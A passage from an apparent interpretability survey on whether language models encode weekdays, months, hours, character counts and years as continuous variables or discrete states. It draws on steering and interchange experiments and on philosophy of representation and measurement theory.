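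The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For small moves along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. The measure above, which combines all directions, gave ratios of only 1.12 for Llama and 1.30 for Mistral. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.34 along the ring, and the combined measure showed essentially no difference.

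English has seven names for days, so the pattern could come from the output vocabulary. To check, the researchers removed the day names from the output distribution. The effect shrank, but its seven peaks remained. The words whose scores followed the pattern most closely were not day names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the day names' vectors than the vectors of random words were.

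### Where the model keeps the hour

To address the midnight question, Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. The hour had its own axis, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday ring, and 99.8 per cent of the variation among hours lay outside that plane.

The small part that remained reproduced the result with "very early" and "very late", since early times moved a day slightly towards the previous one and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring ran evenly through the week, each day would take up about 51 degrees, and midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as far as the time phrases did.

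They then tested whether the model uses the shift to predict an hour. The prompts ended just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they averaged the model's probabilities over the 24 hours to get a predicted hour. Moving "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part that ran along the ring. Moving the activation the same distance along the remaining direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it.

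So the model does represent midnight on Tuesday, but as Tuesday combined with a late hour, as in a timetable with days across the top and hours down the side. In such a timetable, 11 p.m. on Tuesday and 1 a.m. on Wednesday are in different columns and near opposite ends, though they would be neighbours on a continuous ring of time.

### Doubt between two days

Points between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is right. If a model averaged its Monday and Wednesday vectors to represent "Monday or Wednesday", the result would point towards Tuesday but have about 62 per cent of the usual length. Gupta and colleagues looked for such averages using 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The wording ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other.

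The activations showed little sign of averaging. For days two or three apart, they formed two clusters, each near the spoke of one of the named days. As the wording became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre without turning towards the other day. For days two apart, their distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. A plot of averages alone would have hidden the two clusters, because their average lies between them even if no activation does. For adjacent days, the clusters were too close to separate cleanly.

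Uncertainty here lowers the feature's strength without changing its value. As with the character count, length alone can't identify a second candidate, so if the model also represents Wednesday, it must do so outside this plane or at another token. These readings come from the end of the sentence. In ordinary text, the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name, so readings there may miss some of what the model represents about the two days.

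### Ordinary text

Prompts written for an experiment might miss activations that fall in the gaps between days when a model reads ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. At first the gaps looked full, because activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart.

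Most of this scatter came from the context. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This removed the effect of context that all seven days shared. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. Context had moved the whole ring around the plane, so a plot without this correction would have made the ring look continuous.

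However, every excerpt ended in one of the seven names, so the search could not have found other words, such as "weekend", that might belong in the gaps.

### What the weekday result rules out

These experiments are strong evidence against weekdays being represented as a continuous variable. They are consistent with either a variable with seven values or seven properties, since both would give seven states. The results are a bigger problem for the manifold view, which needs the fitted curve to have meaning along its whole length.

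Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weekday is only one concept and, because it is already discrete, may be especially likely to look discrete in a model. They also acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days might be specific to the curve they fitted, since a different path from Monday to Tuesday could stay within states the model uses. They reply that the fitted curve is what other researchers interpret and steer along, so its failure matters either way. The sensitivity measure is another weakness, because nobody fully understands what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states a model uses. The time-of-day and natural-text results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this measure.

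### Quantities that really are continuous

A language model can also track quantities that have intermediate values. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations traced a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another at right angles to it as the spread varied.

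The researchers trained probes to recognise nine means, spaced 50 apart. The probes' directions changed gradually with the mean, and the researchers could estimate the direction for a mean of 350 from the directions for 300 and 400 without training a new probe. They point out that we wouldn't expect this of probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, because nothing connects those categories.

They also steered the model's belief from a mean of 300 towards 700. A mean of 500 along the way could reflect either an intermediate belief or an equal mixture of the two original distributions, but the mixture would have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224, instead of 100. Steering in a straight line produced a much wider spread at a mean of 500, while steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. However, the curve passed through the average activation for 500, and the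 intervention was at the last layer, where smooth change is easy to get. An early-layer test like the one for weekdays would be more informative.

The model's activations took yet another route between two beliefs. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The activations therefore left the curve of means with a fixed spread and crossed a region that represents greater uncertainty. This region has a meaning, but it depends on both the mean and the spread, and Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the surface for both quantities by adding their separate curves together.

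To test temperature, Bhalla and colleagues steered layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is" and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly, as did those for words about age and colour. However, the probabilities of day names also changed smoothly when they steered from Wednesday to Thursday. Because the result is the same for weekdays as for temperature, this test can't show which of them is continuous.

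Release years are a better case, because Modell's steering in Llama 2-7b worked best in the first half of the network. The years the model gave tended to move with the target year. But the score counted any answer within two years of the target, so it can't show whether the answers shifted evenly or in small steps. Steering towards the 1950s also made the model less likely to give a year at all.

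Images avoid the problem that text offers only a limited set of words. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, showed three models images of shapes in 100 evenly spaced hues. The average activations formed an uneven closed loop, with the hues English speakers call green bunched tightly together. The hues between the named colours also seemed to matter for the models' behaviour. When the models had to pick which of several coloured squares was most like a target, similarity between the hues' vectors correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel.

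This is evidence of a graded code, but Savietto and colleagues steered only between six named colours. Their loop also comes from the vision component's output, so the language model's layers could still sort the hues into a few states. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow to red, from a line to a square, or from a standing figure to a lying one. The intermediate images fell along a straight line between the two end concepts. These positions are consistent with continuity, but they don't show what a model would do with an activation placed at one of them.

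### A test for a new concept

Suppose a language model arranges the eight main compass directions in a circle. A researcher could first give it bearings that have no common name, such as 67 degrees, about halfway between north-east and east. If the ring is continuous, the activations for these bearings should fall between those for the named directions, in the right order, even if the researcher left them out when fitting the curve. Rewording the prompt without changing the bearing should move the activations much less. If the ring is a set of separate states, the activations should gather at the named directions, or differ from them mainly along some other axis, as the hours did.

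The researcher would then steer the activation from north-east to east in an early layer and ask for the bearing in degrees, so that the answer isn't limited to eight names. If the ring is continuous, the answers should pass through 55, 67 and 80, but if it is a ring of states, they should stay near 45 and then jump to about 90. The researcher would need to check the whole distribution of answers, because answers split evenly between 45 and 90 would also average about 67. Moving the activation the same distance off the ring would show whether the ring itself was responsible.

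The result could also fall between the two. If the answers changed slowly near the named directions and quickly between them, but still passed through every value, the variable would be continuous with some of its values crowded together, like the green hues. Repeating the test at several layers would show whether the crowding was there from the start or later layers turned a smooth code into steps.

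## Whether the network computes with the curve

Seven separate states on a ring could represent seven properties or seven values of one variable, and their arrangement can't settle which. Many philosophers hold that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. If they are right, the day of the week is a variable for a network when the later layers that read the ring treat the seven states as values of one thing.

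### Why use matters

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to neural networks. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from correlation alone whether the state represents dogs and sometimes misfires, or correctly represents "a dog or a badly lit horse". Similarly, a direction in a language model might activate on both "Monday" and the French word "mon". If later layers use the direction to work out dates, we have a reason to say that it represents Monday and that "mon" triggers it by mistake.

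Ruth Millikan developed an influential account of this kind in 1984. On her view, a signal's content depends on what its consumer, the system that uses the signal, evolved to do with it. A honeybee's dance is about the location of nectar because other bees use the dance to fly there. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that a brain with many layers and feedback loops often has no single consumer for each state. The same problem arises for transformers, because every later layer can read the residual stream.

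Shea starts instead from a task the whole system performs. On this account, a state of the system represents the condition that most directly explains why the system succeeds at the task, given how it works inside. For example, some cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark moving things, which are usually flies. Saying that the frog catches small dark things explains how it feeds itself only if we add that they are usually food, so Shea takes the cells to represent food.

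Neural networks didn't evolve, but Shea allows functions to come from learning or design. Landau and Keren think this makes Shea's account suitable for language models, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise treats training as a selection process that can give internal states their functions.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that even proving that a state has a causal role may not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls the strike at prey, but they still debate what the region represents. Similarly, the swaps that Engels and colleagues made on the weekday circle show that later layers use the circle, but not whether those layers use its order.

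### Seven detectors or one rotation

Suppose the days lie on a flat circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and a later layer has to produce the next day. It could use seven detectors, each with a threshold high enough that it fires for one day only. The Monday detector writes "Tuesday" to the output, the Tuesday detector writes "Wednesday", and so on. Or the layer could turn every point (x, y) by 51.4 degrees:

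new x = 0.62x − 0.78y
new y = 0.78x + 0.62y.

The rotation takes Monday to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday, and takes Thursday from (−0.90, 0.43) to about (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday. The detectors and the rotation give the same answers for all seven days.

Unlike the detectors, the rotation depends on the order of the points. Suppose training had put the days around the circle alphabetically, as Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. The detectors would work just as well once they were aimed at the new positions. But no single rotation would take each day to the next, because Tuesday would be four places after Monday, and Wednesday only one place after Tuesday. The detectors treat the days as seven properties that happen to lie on a circle, whereas the rotation treats them as ordered values of a variable.

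Shea also holds that a match between relations inside a system and relations in the world counts towards content only if later processing is systematically sensitive to the internal relations. Processing that works like a look-up table, with a separate reaction to each symbol, doesn't meet this condition. Shea takes an example from Robert Cummins, in which a toy car is steered by a pin that slides along a slit in a card. The slit has the same bends as the track. If the car finds its place on the card by moving the pin in step with its wheels, it relies on distances along the card. If a sensor instead set the pin's position afresh at every moment, the car would no longer rely on those distances, even though the card would have the same shape.

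Camp's (2021) review, *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, contrasts two natural systems of representation. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and each call could have its own mechanism. Many animals have an internal register whose activity rises with the number of things they perceive. One rule links each level of activity to a number, so the animal can compare levels, and the register can reach levels it has never reached before.

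### Marks of a variable

The example suggests that a single rule covering all the values is one sign that a real network computes with the curve. Finding a single matrix isn't enough, because if the seven days had perpendicular directions, one matrix could send each day to any other day, and so could store an arbitrary table. On the flat circle, a matrix has only four entries, so where it sends Monday and Tuesday determines where it sends the other five days. We can test the rule by checking those five.

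Another sign that the network computes with the curve is that its responses follow the order of values or the difference between them. If we nudge Monday 10 degrees towards Tuesday, a rotation by one day produces a point 10 degrees past Tuesday, while a detector still produces exactly Tuesday. By this test, the staircase that Gupta and colleagues found at layer 2 looks more like detectors, although a network could correct the nudge and then rotate. The attention heads that compare a line's character count with its width behave more like the rotation, because they respond to the difference between the two numbers all along the curve.

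A reader that follows a rule should also work on values it was not fitted on. Millikan noted that a bee might dance at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical even if no bee had done so before. The dance would still send other bees off at 42.5 degrees to the sun, because they evolved to respond to angles in general. Similarly, a rotation learned from six days works on the seventh, while six strict detectors, one for each of those days, do not respond to it.

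This last test is weaker if the detectors overlap. Suppose a layer has no detector for Thursday, but its Wednesday and Friday detectors both respond weakly to Thursday. They write weak "Thursday" and "Saturday" vectors, and the sum points to Friday, the right answer. A set of broad detectors can therefore approximate a rotation, so we have to look at how the whole set behaves.

### Six months after August

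Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B is the most detailed study of whether a language model computes with its calendar circles. They asked the model which month comes a given number of months after another, asked similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and gave it plain sums such as "6+8=". To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating half a turn around the circle of months.

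Their main tool was the interchange intervention, which sets part of a network's state to the value it would have had on a different input. For example, they run the model on "What month is two months after April?" and "What month is six months after October?", then copy a small part of the activation from the October run into the April run. The new answer shows what the copied part holds. If it holds the starting month, the model should output "December", two months after October. If it holds the number of months to add, the model should output "October", six months after April. If it holds the finished answer, the model should output "April", the answer to the October question.

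To find the right part, they searched for a subspace of up to 16 dimensions. If h₁ is the activation for the April question, h₂ is the one for the October question, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning the subspace, the new activation is

h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁).

The matrix RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so everything else about the April question stays the same. The researchers trained R to make the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible, then tested it on pairs of questions left out of training.

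At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting value or the amount to add separately. For months, weekdays and hours, these swaps gave the predicted answer in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swaps of the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the finished answer worked in 85 to 98 per cent of cases across the three tasks. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. The pattern was similar for sums, although the two numbers were harder to separate, with success rates of 62 and 64 per cent.

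### Swapping sums and months

These results show where the model combines its inputs but not how. To test whether it adds them as ordinary numbers, Feucht and colleagues copied the layer-18 activations from "6+8=" into questions about months. The model tended to answer "February". For sums of up to 24, it converted the copied number to the right month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, it converted the number correctly at least 40 per cent of the time.

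They then copied in the other direction, putting the state from "six months after August" into a sum. The model tended to answer "14". It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never gave a month. They suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions involve small sums, which don't require the model to represent the hundreds.

This second swap is the strongest evidence against rotation around the circle of months. On that circle, 3 and 15 are the same point, because both mean March. But when the researchers copied states from questions with those two sums, the model gave different numbers. For questions the model got wrong, such as "Twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), copying the state into a plain sum still produced the correct total in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn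 the total into a month.

The interchange search could have found subspaces that make swaps work within one task for some unrelated reason. The swaps between tasks are harder to explain that way, because the researchers trained each subspace only on its own task, never on moving a sum into a month question.

The model's errors also fit ordinary addition. With amounts of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the amount was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was higher. For weekdays, the rates were 95 and 65 per cent. Larger amounts are harder in any case, but even when the amount was no more than one cycle, most errors came from questions that pass the end of the year, week or day. A circle has no start or end, so if the model computed with one, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

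### Other circles

When the model adds, it uses circles whose periods don't match the calendar's. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to find waves of different periods in the layer-18 activations, then applied the same probes to the calendar questions. The sums of month and weekday numbers also lay on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The period-10 circle puts 14 at position 4 and 2 at position 2, even though both numbers mean February on a calendar.

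The researchers also steered along these circles. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. When they moved the activation to the position for 6 on each circle, the model tended to answer "June". The probes were fitted without any months, so their success meets the test of working on cases outside the fit. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, and the intervention worked unevenly, largely failing for "three months after January", for example.

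The calculation relies on the 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP that the model also uses for plain sums. The table shows accuracy with those neurons set to zero, and with only those neurons kept in that MLP. The calendar rows cover amounts of up to one cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
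| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Individually, some of these neurons look like detectors. One multiplies two signals, one strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the other strong when the amount to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. But the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum on the circle of period 5, so together they act roughly like a rotation. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only those two shifted probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the right one. The group therefore seems to represent a variable, even though each neuron responds to a property.

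The evidence is less consistent for weekdays, which have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday states into sums, the answers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They are confident that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays, but they have no good explanation for either numbering and don't claim to know which one, if any, the model uses.

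### What the calendar circle does

Using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still has a circle in every layer at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, where the model adds, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer starts to form at layer 18. The probe searched only the top five principal components, so it could have missed a fainter circle. But a fainter circle of months would not explain how the model distinguishes 3 from 15, because both numbers fall at the same point on a circle of 12 months.

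These findings are compatible with Engels and colleagues' swaps. They changed the weekday circle at the day's own token in early layers, before the model had copied the day to the last token. In Llama, the amount to add reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the starting day or month follows by layer 18. If the circle is changed before then, the model copies the wrong day and adds the amount to that day. The circle can therefore carry the day to the calculation even if the model doesn't use the circle to add. Similarly, someone might read eight o'clock from a wall clock, add six on paper to get 14, and write down two o'clock. Moving the clock's hands beforehand would change the answer, even though the person did the addition on paper.

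Somewhere between the month's token and layer 18, the model has to turn a position on the circle into a number. It could do this with twelve detectors, one for each month, or with a rule that follows the circle's order. Feucht and colleagues did not determine which it uses, or how later layers turn 14 into February.

The circle that appears after the addition also affects the answer, which changed when Wurgaft and colleagues steered along it at layer 28. By then the sum is complete, and the remaining layers mainly select a word. A transformer does this by comparing its final activation with a separate vector for each word, much like having a detector for each day. The order of the circle affects which other days receive some probability, but this doesn't show that the model uses the circle to work out the answer.

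### One state with several readers

More than one part of a network can use the same activation. Suppose one part determines whether the Sunday timetable applies, and another calculates the date of a meeting. The first needs only a Sunday detector, while the second might use a rotation. The first would then use the activation as a property and the second would use it as the value of a variable, so the use criterion might give no single answer.

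Some philosophers accept this outcome. In one of Shea's examples, a chicken that spots a predator makes a call that both warns other chickens and signals to the predator that it has been seen. Baker and colleagues similarly allow several correct accounts of what a state is for, because a system can use one state for several purposes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats such cases as a general limitation of theories based on use, which often leave content indeterminate.

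A better reply is that one content can sometimes explain all the uses. Shea discusses a region of the human brain that seems to register number in the same way for objects, tones and flashes of light. A shared representation of number explains how people can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw objects. This is a reason to prefer it to saying that the region represents the number of objects in one task and the number of tones in another. In the timetable example, the day of the week explains what both readers do, because the Sunday detector responds to one of its values. "Sunday or not" can't explain how the other reader gets from Tuesday to Wednesday.

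The content also doesn't have to change whenever the task does. Shea describes an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the direction of moving dots, depending on a cue. Their brain activity carried both kinds of information throughout, but only the cued kind affected their choice. Shea argues that the activity represents both throughout, because the unused information would have guided the choice if the cue had been different.

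This reply favours the variable only if at least one reader follows the order of the values. If every reader of the weekday circle were a detector, a list of seven properties would explain the network's behaviour just as well. For months in Llama, the addition neurons follow an order, but they read the months as numbers. A different task might have a reader that uses the circle itself. To work out how many months lie between July and September, a layer could compare two points on the circle directly, much as the attention heads compare a character count with a line width. Feucht and colleagues did not test such questions, or questions that count backwards.

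## What structure an activation must preserve to encode a quantity

A code can preserve more or less of a variable's structure. For example, if a network encoded the months on a circle, a layer that compared July with September would need the circle to preserve the distance between them, while a layer that only checked for August would just need August's activation to differ from those of the other eleven months. Measurement theory, which grew out of attempts to explain when numbers can stand for weights or sensations, gives a way to describe how much structure a code preserves.

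### Weights on a balance

With a pan balance, we can observe which of two objects is heavier, and we can put two objects on one pan and treat them as one. Write a ≿ b if a is at least as heavy as b, and a∘b for a and b together. A measurement of weight gives each object a positive number f such that

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b, and
f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b).

Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory* that measurement theory has to establish whether numbers can represent a quantity and how much choice we have in assigning them. A representation theorem gives conditions under which such numbers exist. For weight, "heavier" must be transitive, adding the same object to both pans of a balance must not change which side goes down, and enough copies of a light object must outweigh a heavy one.

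A uniqueness theorem describes the other assignments that would work equally well. Suppose n objects all balance one another, and a is one of them. One assignment f gives the whole pile n·f(a), and another assignment f* gives it n·f*(a). These values differ by the factor f(a)/f*(a), which is the same for a pile of any size. Switching from f to f* therefore only changes the unit, like switching from pounds to kilograms.

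Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out the general theory of measurement in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). They define measurement as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. To apply this to a network, we can treat activations as the objects and the variable's values as the numbers, then ask which relations among activations match relations among values.

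### Four scales and the cycles they leave out

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how we can change their numbers without making them less useful. The numbers on football shirts form a nominal scale, since they still identify the players after any reshuffling. Mineral hardness is ordinal, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. Celsius temperature is an interval scale. Equal differences stay equal when we change its unit and zero, as Fahrenheit does, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Length is a ratio scale, where we can change only the unit. Each scale preserves everything the previous one does.

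Stevens treated counting as a ratio scale, but Luce and Suppes call it absolute because it leaves no unit to choose. Chrisman's *Beyond Stevens*, a paper on geographic data, repeats an example from the philosopher Brian Ellis: we can declare that some object is "1 minch long", but we can't declare that a group contains one apple. The number of characters in a line is a count, so it has the full structure of an absolute scale, even if a network's code for it preserves only the order.

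Cyclic quantities don't fit Stevens's list. Chrisman points out that a bearing of 359 degrees is as far from 0 as a bearing of 1 degree is. Suppose one day counts as after another if it is at most three days later. Thursday then comes after Monday, Sunday after Thursday, and Monday after Sunday. No numbers can preserve this relation, because Monday's number would have to be larger than itself. But we can still say that two differences are equal, since Monday to Wednesday is as long as Saturday to Monday. A cycle therefore has the equal steps of Stevens's interval scales but not their order. If we number the days from 0 to 6, we can start from any day and count in either direction, but any other renumbering changes some of the distances.

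### A test for each scale

The table turns each kind of scale into a relation that activations must mirror and an experiment that would show it.

| Scale | Relation to mirror | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Swap in an activation from another sentence with the same value, then one with a different value. Only the second should change the answer. |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Move an activation along the curve while the model compares its value with a fixed one. The answer should flip once, as the activation passes the fixed value. |
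| Interval | Equal differences | Find the move that turns 20 into 30 and make an equal move from 70. The model should treat the result as 80. |
| Ratio | Sums | Combine the states for 12 and 30 by an operation that is the same for all pairs. The model should treat the result as 42. |
| Cyclic | Equal turns | Apply the turn that takes Monday to Tuesday to Sunday. The model should treat the result as Monday. |

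In several models, the activations for weekdays form distinct clusters and swapping them changes the answer, so weekdays pass the nominal test. In GPT-2, the activations for years preserve order but not equal spacing. Modell and colleagues note that the rank correlation is the same whether they use the plain year or their logarithmic scale, so even a perfect rank correlation can support only an ordinal code. Their theorem about path lengths resembles a uniqueness theorem because it fixes the lengths up to a choice of unit.

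Character counts suit the ratio test because joining two strings adds their lengths, as laying two rods end to end does. The count that Gurnee and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches a sum of token lengths, but no single operation combines the states for two strings. A layer in Llama-3.1-8B comes closer to passing the test because it turns two numbers into a state for their total.

### Why wider ranges mean unequal steps

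The features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku cover wider ranges as the count grows. To see what this could do to distances, suppose that the features peak at 10, 20, 40 and 80 characters, which exaggerates the real widening, and that the directions of neighbouring features are always equally far apart. Going from 10 to 20 characters then moves the activation as far as going from 40 to 80. Counting one unit for each move between neighbouring peaks, a count of n lies at position

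log₂(n/10).

The distance from 15 to 25 characters is 0.74 units, more than three times the 0.22 units from 60 to 70, even though both are differences of ten characters. If noise were the same everywhere, 15 and 16 would also be easier to distinguish than 60 and 61.

Gustav Fechner used similar reasoning about sensation in 1860. By Weber's law, the smallest change in a sound's intensity that people notice is roughly proportional to its intensity. Fechner treated each just-noticeable change as an equal step in sensation and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity. Luce and Suppes object that he had no evidence that the steps were equal. The character-count example has the same weakness. If neighbouring features were further apart in activation space at higher counts, each extra character could still move the activation the same distance despite the wider ranges, so researchers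 have to measure the distances between features as well as their ranges.

A successful linear probe doesn't show that the steps are equal either. Regression finds the weighted sum that comes closest to even spacing, so the steps could be nearly even along the probe's direction but uneven along the curve.

Physicists faced a similar problem with thermometers. Different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so two temperature intervals can be equal on one thermometer and unequal on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernst Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until someone chooses a standard. In a network, we can similarly measure intervals by distance along the curve or along the probe's direction. But the choice need not be arbitrary, because we can find out which distance later layers respond to.

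One way to do this needs no measure of distance. In 1964, Luce and John Tukey showed that we can sometimes identify equal steps in two quantities from how they trade off in a joint effect, as temperature and pressure do in the volume of a gas. In the line-breaking task, the count and the line width jointly affect whether the model starts a new line. Suppose a researcher sets the count to 40 and the width to 60, then raises the width to 70 and looks for the count that restores the model's original tendency to break the line. If later layers respond to the space remaining, that count is 50. If the researcher instead starts with a count of 50 and a width of 60, the same change in width would require a count of 60. The steps from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 60 offset the same change in width, so they are equal for the network.

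If later layers responded to the ratio of count to width instead, the restoring counts would be 46.7 and then 54.4, steps of 6.7 and 7.8 characters. The attention heads that align a count with a slightly larger width offer another check. A constant gap would suggest that the heads respond to differences, while a gap that grew from 5 characters at a count of 50 to 15 at a count of 150 would suggest that they respond to ratios. The average gap that Gurnee and colleagues report for each head can't distinguish these cases.

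### Whether any set of states would do

A sceptic could object that preserving structure is too easy a condition to meet. We can pair any seven distinct activations with the days of the week in any order, and call two activations "adjacent" if their days are neighbours. The pairing then preserves the order of the week by construction. The same method works for any set of states and any set of values of the same size, so by this standard seven grains of sand could encode the week.

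Two sets with the same number of members can still differ in structure if the relation is fixed in advance. Luce and Suppes give the example of two sets of equal size where every pair stands in the relation in one set but not in the other. If seven points are spaced evenly around a circle and "adjacent" has to mean nearest in activation space, very few ways of pairing them with the days preserve the order of the week. But a researcher who can choose which dimensions to measure distance in has the same freedom as a probe fitted to labels, which weakens this reply.

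Stevens's liberal definition of measurement accepts any consistent rule for assigning numerals, so it cannot exclude such pairings. The theory in *Foundations of Measurement* is stricter because it requires a relation that we can observe without the numbers. For example, a balance tips toward the heavier object whatever numbers we have written on the objects. In a network, later layers can serve the same purpose as the balance. The attention heads that compare a count with a width respond to a relation between the two activations, whether or not a researcher has labelled them. A component could respond to the sceptic's adjacency only by storing a separate reaction to each state, which would require the states to be distinct but not ordered.

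A drawback of this reply is that a code may no longer have a single scale type. Stevens's final test for a scale is which transformations of its values leave it able to serve its purpose. Suppose one layer checks only whether a line has passed 100 characters. Stretching some parts of the curve and squeezing others would not affect that layer, as long as every count stayed on the same side of the layer's threshold. The same change would disrupt a head that must detect when five characters remain. The curve would therefore be an interval code for the head, but the layer would need only the order of the counts, or even just the division at 100.

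### Whether a curved code is analog

People often use "analog" to mean continuous, which would make a weekday ring with seven separate states digital. Philosophers disagree about this definition. Nelson Goodman, whose account David Lewis discusses in *Analog and Digital*, calls a representation of numbers digital if it is differentiated. Roughly, this means that we could in principle determine exactly which number each mark stands for, even though our measurements are never perfectly precise. An ideal mercury thermometer fails this condition because there is always another height between any two.

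On Goodman's account, the weekday ring is digital, and so is a curve with one exact point for each character count. A loop of hues could be analog if every point on it stood for a slightly different hue. But computers store each entry of an activation with a limited number of bits, so a network's states are all separate and, strictly speaking, none of its codes would be analog.

Lewis argued that Goodman's account wrongly classifies some analog representations as digital. For example, a fuel gauge whose needle moves in notches seems as analog as one whose needle moves smoothly. Maley (2020) makes a similar case in *Analog Computation and Representation*, citing historical analog computers that worked in discrete steps. A digital computer represents 29 by its digits, whereas an analog computer might represent it by 29 volts and add two numbers by adding voltages. On this view, a representation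 is analog when a magnitude in the machine varies with the quantity it represents. Christopher Peacocke and Jacob Beck also explain analog representation by magnitudes that mirror other magnitudes.

Claude's character count partly fits this view, because the activation advances steadily along one direction as the count rises. But it moves back and forth along other directions, so no single coordinate behaves like the voltage throughout. GPT-J's helix for numbers is more of a mixture. Its linear term grows with the number, as a voltage would, but its circle of period 10 puts 27 and 37 in the same place, much as their written numerals share a last digit.

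A weekday ring has no magnitude that grows through the week, because the days form a cycle. But Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that all representations that work by sharing structure with what they represent are analog, and that familiar examples such as thermometers are often just one-dimensional. On this broader account, a ring with only seven states could be analog if later layers use the order of the days. If they use only the day's identity, the ring's shape represents nothing, and the seven states are arbitrary labels, like the numbers on football shirts.

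## Which variable a curve encodes

Even if a curve is continuous and later layers use it, researchers still have to determine which variable it encodes. A curve that follows the year also follows any quantity that rises or falls steadily with the year. Two quite different variables may also vary together in every example the researchers have tried.

### One curve, several labels

GPT-2's curve for the twentieth century passes through the years in order, so it also passes through the values of log(2019 − year) in order. Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curve fit this logarithmic scale best. The table compares year and log(2019 − year) as labels for the curve.

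| Year | Step in years | log(2019 − year) | Step in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | – | 4.78 | – |
| 1920 | 20 | 4.60 | 0.18 |
| 1940 | 20 | 4.37 | 0.23 |
| 1960 | 20 | 4.08 | 0.29 |
| 1980 | 20 | 3.66 | 0.41 |

Years and their logarithms correspond one to one, so no input could change one without changing the other. More data about years can't determine whether a curve should be labelled "year" or "logarithm of the year". The two labels differ only in which steps between years count as equal.

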